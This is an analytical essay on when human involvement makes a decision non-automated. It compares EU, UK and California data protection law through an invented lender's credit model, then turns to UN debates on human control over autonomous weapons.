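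In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had looked into the cases. The court found this involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or how well qualified they were. It found that Ola had also made automated decisions, and ordered the company to explain how it used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

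In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority went further and fined Uber €824,990,000. It was acting on a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that cooperated on the case, explains that Uber had suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some over low ratings. The Dutch authority considered these to be automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention".

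People at Uber must have decided which patterns suggested fraud and how low a rating had to fall. Drivers' ratings also came from human passengers. The authority evidently counted neither group as intervening in a deactivation. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and says its policies include human reviews. It plans to appeal, so the finding may be overturned. But even Uber's public defence relies on the people who review cases, not the engineers who built the system.

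### Credit scores and earlier automated steps

An automated step can settle a case before anyone reviews it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision.

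The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. Otherwise people could have gone unprotected, because the agency could have said that it decided nothing and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

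Suppose the invented lender bought its scores from an agency, and its loan officers refused 98 of every 100 applicants who scored above 0.22. Although an officer would sign each refusal, the agency would probably already have made an automated decision. If the officers approved half of those applicants after reading their files, it would be much harder to say that they drew strongly on the score.

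The judgment therefore moves the legally important decision to an earlier stage. This makes it harder to argue that upstream people count, because the people who designed SCHUFA's scoring method worked at that stage and the court still treated the scores as automated.

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argued that attention to the final step of a process with several stages can distract from the importance of earlier ones. They also pointed out that a process may have adequate human input in general while leaving some people with none. For example, the invented lender can truthfully report that loan officers decide 500 applications a month, but the 2,300 people it refuses automatically get no human input.

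They were also concerned that early automation can rule out some results before a person becomes involved. If the lender had money for only 100 loans a month, its software could cut 10,000 applications to a shortlist of 200, from which officers would choose carefully. A person would approve every loan, but the software would have eliminated 9,800 applicants. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, raised a similar problem with software that estimates how much a customer will pay. If staff use the estimate to set the price of insurance or credit, Article 22 does not apply because a person makes the final decision.

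The SCHUFA judgment, which came after that review, partly answers the objection, because a court could now treat the shortlist or the estimate as a decision in its own right. But Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find clear and consistent rules for many realistic systems, and the judgment's phrase "draws strongly" is not such a rule. They also worried that companies would overlook automation at early stages. Counting the people who work at those stages as human involvement would make that problem worse, because a company could then cite the designers of the shortlist as well as the officers who used it.

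### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that law with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The phrase "in the taking of the decision" favours a narrow reading of who counts as involved, since a programmer may influence a decision without being involved in taking it.

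The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that merely designing or building a system "does not count as meaningful human involvement". The ICO reasons that design happens long before any decision about a real person, so it cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome.

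The conclusion is sound, but the reason given for it is a little too strong. The designer who chose 0.22 did alter the outcome for the applicant at 0.23, whose file would have gone to a loan officer under a higher limit. A better reason is that the designer could not consider that applicant's circumstances when she chose the limit.

The ICO lists what a person should do or have for her involvement to be meaningful. She should:

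- assess the decision at a point where she can have an actual impact on it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have suitable training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

The lender's programmer may understand the system's logic better than any loan officer, but she meets none of the other criteria for a particular applicant. The labellers are unlikely to meet even that one, since they never see a score. A loan officer with half an hour and real discretion can meet all five. An officer who follows the score after thirty seconds may have the authority and training, but she hasn't assessed the application.

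Involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while somebody can still change it. This excludes even some people who do far more than write the original code, such as Carol, the designer who reviews the limits every month. Her reviews can protect next month's applicants, but she takes no part in decisions the software has already made. The monthly check of 200 refusals wouldn't be enough either. The ICO says occasional spot-checks are insufficient because some decisions go unchecked, and this lender would already have sent letters to the 200 applicants whose refusals it checked.

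The ICO also considers a decision automated if somebody only enters the data and the system then decides. A clerk who typed in the application for the woman at 0.23 would not be meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the refusal came minutes later.

In one situation, the ICO attributes a result to a person who acted in advance. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the ICO regards the business's choice as the decision. The machine only applies a simple rule and makes no separate decision.

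The lender shouldn't be able to argue that "refuse everyone above 0.22" is a simple rule too, because the score comes from an evaluation of the applicant's personal information, and the ICO treats such an evaluation as a decision. If a programmer instead writes a rule that refuses everyone without a salary, and it refuses the man living on his severance payment, the lender would have a better argument that a human made that choice in advance. The ICO's example doesn't settle this case. It would be odd if the law didn't cover a cruder system, particularly since the man might need a human to look at his file just as much. The EDPS includes systems that apply predefined rules in its own account of automated decision-making.

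The guidance is a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the earlier version will remain available until the new one is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator planned to publish the final text that summer, but in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code probably won't take effect before 2027.

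Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. In principle, these regulations could count people who design systems, though that would be hard to reconcile with the words "taking of the decision".

The Act also contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. Under it, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An official who could have stopped a decision but never looked at it would be enough to keep it out of that category. A designer could claim that she had an opportunity to "influence" the decision, but the text refers to the process of making that decision, which normally begins after she has finished her work. Parliament could evidently have written a test based on opportunity alone for lenders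 and most other organisations too, but it chose a more demanding one.

### California's human reviewer

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement, which requires a reviewer who does three things:

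- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output, together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This excludes upstream people more plainly than the GDPR does, because nobody can review an output before it exists. The lender's programmer might well know how to interpret a score of 0.23. But she wrote the code before the model produced that score, so she can't have analysed it.

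The test also makes a careful loan officer valuable to the lender, since the rules don't cover decisions she really reviews. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that Colorado's privacy law is broader, covering "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing as well as solely automated processing. A legislator who worries about careless reviewers may prefer Colorado's approach, because a company there can't avoid the law entirely by adding a person.

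### Builders and overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates upstream work in much more detail than any of these privacy laws. It lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the lender's model would normally be a high-risk system. The lender would be both a provider, because it developed the model, and a deployer, because it uses the model.

Article 10 sets standards for the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. Providers must follow suitable practices for design choices and for collecting and preparing data, and preparation expressly includes labelling. They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. At the lender, this would mean checking how the instruction to the 25 labellers defines "unsound", and whether they apply it consistently. Such a check might have caught the labeller who marked every file with a salary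 gap as unsound.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Depending on the system, the overseers should be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, and avoid trusting it too much. They should also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system. Some of the oversight measures are for the provider to build in, and others are for the deployer to put in place.

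Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The lender could choose a programmer, but she would need time to monitor the system and the authority to intervene. Her earlier work on the code would not replace either.

Together, the three articles make it difficult to treat building a system as overseeing it. Article 10 governs data preparation. Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for someone to oversee the system later, and Article 26 requires the deployer to find that person. If designing the system counted as oversight, a provider would satisfy Article 14 simply by designing it, and Article 26 would not need to specify who should oversee it.

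The AI Act doesn't require a human in the loop of every high-risk decision, though. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, and argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a different, corrective role. The final Act supports their argument. It keeps the 2021 draft's two-person check for certain biometric identifications but has no similar rule for credit decisions. Someone who monitors a lender's system and can suspend it might satisfy Article 14 without reading any refused applications before the lender sends the refusal letters.

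A loan officer's careful reading of the file at 0.20 takes that decision outside Article 22, but it doesn't take the model outside the AI Act, because a system can be high-risk even when a human formally makes the final decision. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* makes this point about AI used in employment, and gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the requirements for this group of high-risk systems start to apply. EU legislators had originally set August 2026.

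### Proposals to reach beyond the single decision

Marco Almada argued in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) that the GDPR's right to human intervention should affect how developers build a system, as well as what happens after somebody complains. Developers would have to design systems so that people can contest their decisions.

Designers could do this by putting a link in the refusal letter that sends the application to a loan officer, with the main reasons for the score. Almada's proposal therefore gives designers a larger legal role than Article 22 appears to give them. They would still only be preparing for intervention, because the link doesn't help the applicant who scored 0.23 until a loan officer reads her file.

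Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is more critical of the right itself. He examines the reasons people give for it, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He wants the law to secure human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" rather than grant a general right to humans in the loop.

His proposal would make upstream people more important, and some of the evidence favours it. A reviewer can make decisions worse by trusting a faulty recommendation. The EDPS reports a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Better design might have prevented more of those errors than adding another reviewer would have.

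But "failed on all counts" seems too harsh after the Dutch decision on Uber. If the courts uphold it, the €825 million fine gives companies a strong reason to put a capable person into decisions that can end someone's income. A right can also give a driver whom the software wrongly flags for fraud the chance to explain himself to somebody, which improving the next version of the software will not do.

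Neither proposal helps a lender that wants to count its existing labellers. Adams-Prassl thinks the law should require something other than a human in the loop. That would be a reason to change Article 22, but the lender has to comply with the current article until legislators change it.

### The applicant at 0.23

The table assumes that each law applies to the invented lender from the date on which its duties take effect.

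| Law | How it treats the refusal at 0.23 | What it offers the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, and allowed only under an exception | Human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal, if the lender relies on a contract or consent |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, but generally allowed with safeguards | Information, a chance to make her case, human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal |
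| California's rules | Made by automated decision-making technology | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10, 14 and 26 | The output of a high-risk system | Checks on the training data and trained overseers of the system, but no right under these articles to have a person decide |

In the EU, the lender would first have to justify automating the refusal. It could argue that automation is necessary for entering into loan contracts, because reading another 2,300 files a month would require more staff. That argument is reasonable, but regulators interpret necessity narrowly, and the lender already has officers who read 500 files. Asking applicants for explicit consent might be safer, if they had a real choice.

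The applicant could also ask how the lender had reached its decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put that claim before the authority or court concerned, and can't simply refuse to explain. The designers' and labellers' work would matter to her here. If the explanation showed that a two-month gap in her salary had raised her score, she could reply that the factory had closed and she now had a new job.

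British law would let the lender refuse her automatically without relying on a contract or consent, as long as it did not use especially sensitive data, such as information about her health. The lender would have to tell her about the decision and let her obtain human intervention. That right would be of little use to her unless the person who intervened could change the result.

In California she might get less than the table shows, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that financial companies handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That exemption covers much of the data in ordinary consumer lending. An employer that used similar software to reject job applicants would find it harder to avoid the rules.

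The British and European rights to human intervention depend on people asking for it. If one in ten of the 2,300 refused applicants asked, the lender's officers would have 230 more files to read each month, which would take 115 hours at half an hour each. No person would have considered the other 2,070 applications.

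## Autonomous weapons: human control spread over the life cycle

Governments argue mostly about what people must do before an autonomous weapon is used, because a later review can't help someone it has killed. When software refuses a loan, by contrast, the applicant can sometimes have a person look at her file afterwards. Some governments hold that people control a weapon partly through its design and testing. This position comes closer than data protection law does to counting upstream work as having a human in the loop.

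The debate takes place mainly in Geneva, at meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, more recently in a group of government experts.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by what the operator still has to do. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input once somebody has activated it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that this includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which don't need the operator's approval to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon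 is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, like a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen.

Under the directive, the US Department of Defense must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is an instruction to designers, but commanders and operators exercise the judgement. The department also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

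The American government said in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term, and that the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It also said that people could exercise judgement over the use of force by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually. According to CNAS (2023), an American think tank, the phrase has been central to the US position at the UN, and the 2023 revision left it unchanged. The Arms Control Association complained that the revision again did not clarify it. The complaint is fair, because it is hard to show that a weapon falls short of a standard with no minimum.

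Other parts of the directive are more definite. Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions and retest it if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for an urgent military need. Like the manager who approves the release of the lender's model, these officials can block a system before it is used.

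In August 2018 the United States explained, in a paper on human-machine interaction for the UN group, how work done before a weapon is used contributes to control. The paper's central idea was that a weapon should carry out the intentions of its commanders and operators. Engineers help by building and testing a weapon that behaves as expected, trainers by teaching people what it can and cannot do, and designers by making its controls clear. If all this works, a commander who intends a lawful attack is more likely to get one.

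Arthur Samuel thought a machine carried out its programmer's intentions, whereas in the American argument the programmer's job is to make the weapon carry out someone else's intentions.

The same paper warned that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, if she pressed a button by reflex to approve each strike the weapon recommended. The loan officer who gives each file thirty seconds has the same problem. The paper added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. A commander does this when she decides to use an automatic mode in a particular attack, but good engineering doesn't mean that anyone has made such a decision.

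### Six stages of human involvement

The United Kingdom went further in its 2018 paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, arguing that governments should consider human control across the whole cycle of developing a weapon and choosing its targets, not only when somebody fires it. A touchpoint is a point in that cycle where people can influence what the weapon does.

The UN group's chair drew a similar set of stages as an arc, which became known as the "sunrise" diagram. The group listed the stages in its 2018 report. The examples in this table are illustrative.

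| Stage | People working on a weapon | Nearest equivalent at the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction before development | Ministers decide what kinds of weapon to seek | Managers set the goal |
| Research and development | Engineers design the weapon and train its software | Designers, programmers and labellers build the model |
| Testing, evaluation and certification | Testers measure its errors and lawyers review it | Testers count mistakes and a manager approves the release |
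| Deployment, training, command and control | Commanders train crews and plan a mission | The lender trains its loan officers |
| Use and abort | A crew activates the weapon and may be able to stop it | A loan officer decides at 0.20, and nobody looks at 0.23 |
| Assessment after use | Analysts check what the weapon hit | Analysts check repayments and staff read complaints |

The diagram is a good guide to where a government could improve a weapon, but it doesn't show how much control people need at each stage, or whether a lot of control during testing makes up for having none during use. A government could list thousands of people in the first four rows and none in the fifth.

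The British themselves don't claim this would be enough. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's last session, the British delegate warned that looking too narrowly at one point in the life cycle would miss important forms of governance. But she also said it was critical to keep human judgement in applying the law, including when judging the expected effects of an attack. On this view, upstream measures help put those judgements into practice.

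### The Red Cross and the particular attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, focused its 2018 reply on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, partly for legal reasons. People who plan or carry out an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. An engineer can't make these judgements years in advance because she doesn't know, for example, whether refugees will be crossing a targeted bridge at the time of the attack.

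The ICRC's delegate told the UN group in 2026 that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes requirements for testing and predictability as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful".

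In a hypothetical case, testers find that a weapon mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle once in 5,000 sightings in desert, but once in 50 on farmland. The commander needs those figures to choose responsibly, but only she knows that today's target area is farmland and that the harvest has started.

Crootof and colleagues object that a definition centred on selecting and attacking targets leaves out the people who build and train systems that recommend them. If software searches surveillance data for buildings to bomb and an officer picks from the list it suggests, a person has selected every target, so the weapon is not autonomous under that definition. Yet the people who trained the software may have had more effect than the officer on which buildings appear on the list.

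An accident in March 2003 gives the objection some support. An American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they were based on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to trust the system.

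Whoever set those criteria deserved scrutiny, and a rule covering only the crew would have missed the problem. But that person was not overseeing the launch. The crew could have waited, and if it had, according to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and many governments have asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers an answer that draws on theories of moral responsibility in which a person can control something without operating it directly.

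They set two conditions, and a system must meet both:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances, however much software or machinery lies between the people and the effects.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the system's design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for them.

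Tracking concerns how the whole system behaves. Soldiers' surrender is a strong reason not to shoot them, so a weapon that would shoot them anyway fails to track that reason. A person in the loop doesn't guarantee tracking, since she may be too hurried to notice a white flag.

Tracing connects the outcome to someone who can answer for it. Philosophers often illustrate this with a drunk driver, who may be unable to control his car when he hits someone but is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. The connection can go back to an earlier time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly include a system's designers. A designer who knows how a weapon chooses targets and how often it errs, and who accepts that people may blame her for its mistakes, could therefore satisfy tracing by herself.

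That doesn't necessarily make her an overseer, because oversight requires somebody to be watching and tracing doesn't. The farmer who rigged a shotgun to his barn door satisfies tracing, because he knows what it will do and ought to know that people will blame him, but he may be asleep when it goes off. The shotgun fails tracking, however, because it fires at children and burglars alike.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that they were defining control, not oversight, and that control may matter more. A weapon that reliably held its fire whenever there was good reason to would be safer than one with a tired soldier watching it. This is a serious argument for good design, but it depends on showing that the weapon really does respond to the relevant reasons, and nobody can list all of them before a battle. If the designers miss one, somebody has to notice in time to act.

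### A landmine

A simple landmine explodes when enough weight presses on it. Its designers know how much weight that takes, and testers can check the fuse thousands of times. This upstream control is extremely tight, yet the mine may kill a child twenty years after the war it was made for. The mine fails the tracking condition because it can't distinguish a child from a soldier, although its designer and the soldier who laid it could both satisfy the tracing condition.

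Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to mines, which separate treaties and policies cover. But the ICRC has proposed applying one lesson from mines to autonomous weapons, by banning those designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines them in very similar words.

Suppose the designer sets the mine to switch itself off after thirty days. This limit is valuable because it protects everybody who walks there later. But the timer is set in advance, so the mine will still be active if villagers return to their fields on the tenth day.

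### A missile-defence system in automatic mode

A ship's radar detects ten missiles 14 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres a second. They will arrive in 20 seconds, so an operator who had to approve each shot would have at most two seconds per missile. In automatic mode, the software classifies the objects by speed and direction and fires unless the operator stops it.

Baum and Laux would place the operator on the loop, though she has so little time that her supervision may be only nominal. Under the directive, the system is autonomous and operator-supervised. The Americans can reply that the important judgement comes earlier, when an officer decides to turn on automatic mode. Singapore's delegate used a similar case in Geneva to argue that people might not be able to intervene meaningfully throughout an air-defence system's operation.

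Norway's delegate answered that constant control was unnecessary. People must be able to apply a judgement to the system when the law requires one. On the ship, an officer might not be able to review each shot, but she should be able to turn off automatic mode if an airliner enters the area.

The ICRC also finds this weapon easier to accept than most, because incoming missiles are military objectives "by nature" and the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets of that kind. The software may track the relevant reasons well in an empty sea, where anything approaching at that speed is almost certainly a missile, but it may not do so near a busy airport. The designers and their code are the same in both places, so the difference has to come from whoever decides when and where to use the automatic mode.

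### A loitering munition

A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a commander launches one to search 100 square kilometres for two hours, set to attack any tank it finds. She hasn't chosen a particular tank, and she may not know whether there is one in the area.

If she had instead seen three tanks at a crossroads and told the munition to attack those three, she would have chosen the targets herself. The UN group's chair made this distinction in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that a specific group of targets means one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The weapon's capabilities also matter,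 whatever its designers intended it for.

Another delegate argued in a United Nations session that the essential question was "who determines the target to be engaged", not the precise moment of attack. This usefully corrects the idea that only last-second involvement counts. The commander who picked out three tanks an hour before the attack made a decision about those tanks, but the labellers and the engineer who wrote the search pattern did not.

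The commander who orders a munition to attack any tank falls somewhere between the engineer and a person who approves each strike. She acts before the munition finds a target, but she knows the place, the day and the purpose of the mission. The lender's closest equivalent would be a manager who looked through the day's applications as a batch and authorised the software to refuse up to fifty of them.

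How much control an operator has over a munition depends on the limits she sets and whether she can still intervene. If a tank crew climbs out to surrender, the munition may recognise the tank but not the surrender. An operator with a video link could call off the attack, unless the enemy had jammed the link. The ICRC points to a different danger with targets that are military only because of their current use. A bus may be carrying troops when a commander approves it as a target, but civilians by the time a weapon strikes it.

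Norway suggested limiting the number of attacks allowed before somebody has to authorise more. With sixty munitions and a limit of ten attacks, a commander would have to give six authorisations and could check the results after each batch. With a limit of one, she would have to authorise every attack separately. The limit lets governments choose a level of control between approving each strike and approving the whole operation once, which the labels "in" and "on" the loop don't easily describe.

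### The UN text on control and judgement

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the UN group's chair asked whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and attacks a target. The draft that followed, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across a weapon's life cycle. It also covered upstream work, asking governments to test weapons realistically and reduce bias, including in data sets.

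But the draft didn't leave control to the developers. Its main measures included:

- a human assessment of legal obligations within a responsible chain of command
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- no significant changes by the system to its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or to make it destroy or disable itself.

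The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and much of the argument was over one paragraph. The chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that using the weapon would comply with the law. He also changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment".

Israel came closest to treating design as sufficient. Its delegate said that people might exercise judgement through "system design", operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without continuous supervision. He objected to requiring a human determination for each use, and wanted the text to focus on whether the result was lawful. This position is consistent and doesn't require claiming that everyone who shaped a weapon took part in the attack. Its weakness is that people usually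 learn whether the result was lawful after the attack, when it is too late to prevent it.

Norway and Pakistan thought the chair's wording asked for too little. Norway pointed out that the law requires constant care in military operations, so people may have to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate worried that a government could meet the requirement by deciding beforehand, in good faith, that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if nobody could restrain it afterwards. He distinguished the care people take from their capacity to act. The distinction also applies to a designer, who may have taken every care and still be unable to stop the weapon she designed.

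The change in word order also mattered. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Pakistan feared that "control" alone might suggest that a machine could exercise it.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair presented it the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law and set out how people exercise them. It also contained measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

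Governments interpreted this agreement differently. Turkey said before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia told the later meeting that governments should decide the specific forms of control for themselves. Austria called the common understanding no minor feat, but regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

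The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

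The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block any text that says system design counts as human judgement, or that it doesn't.
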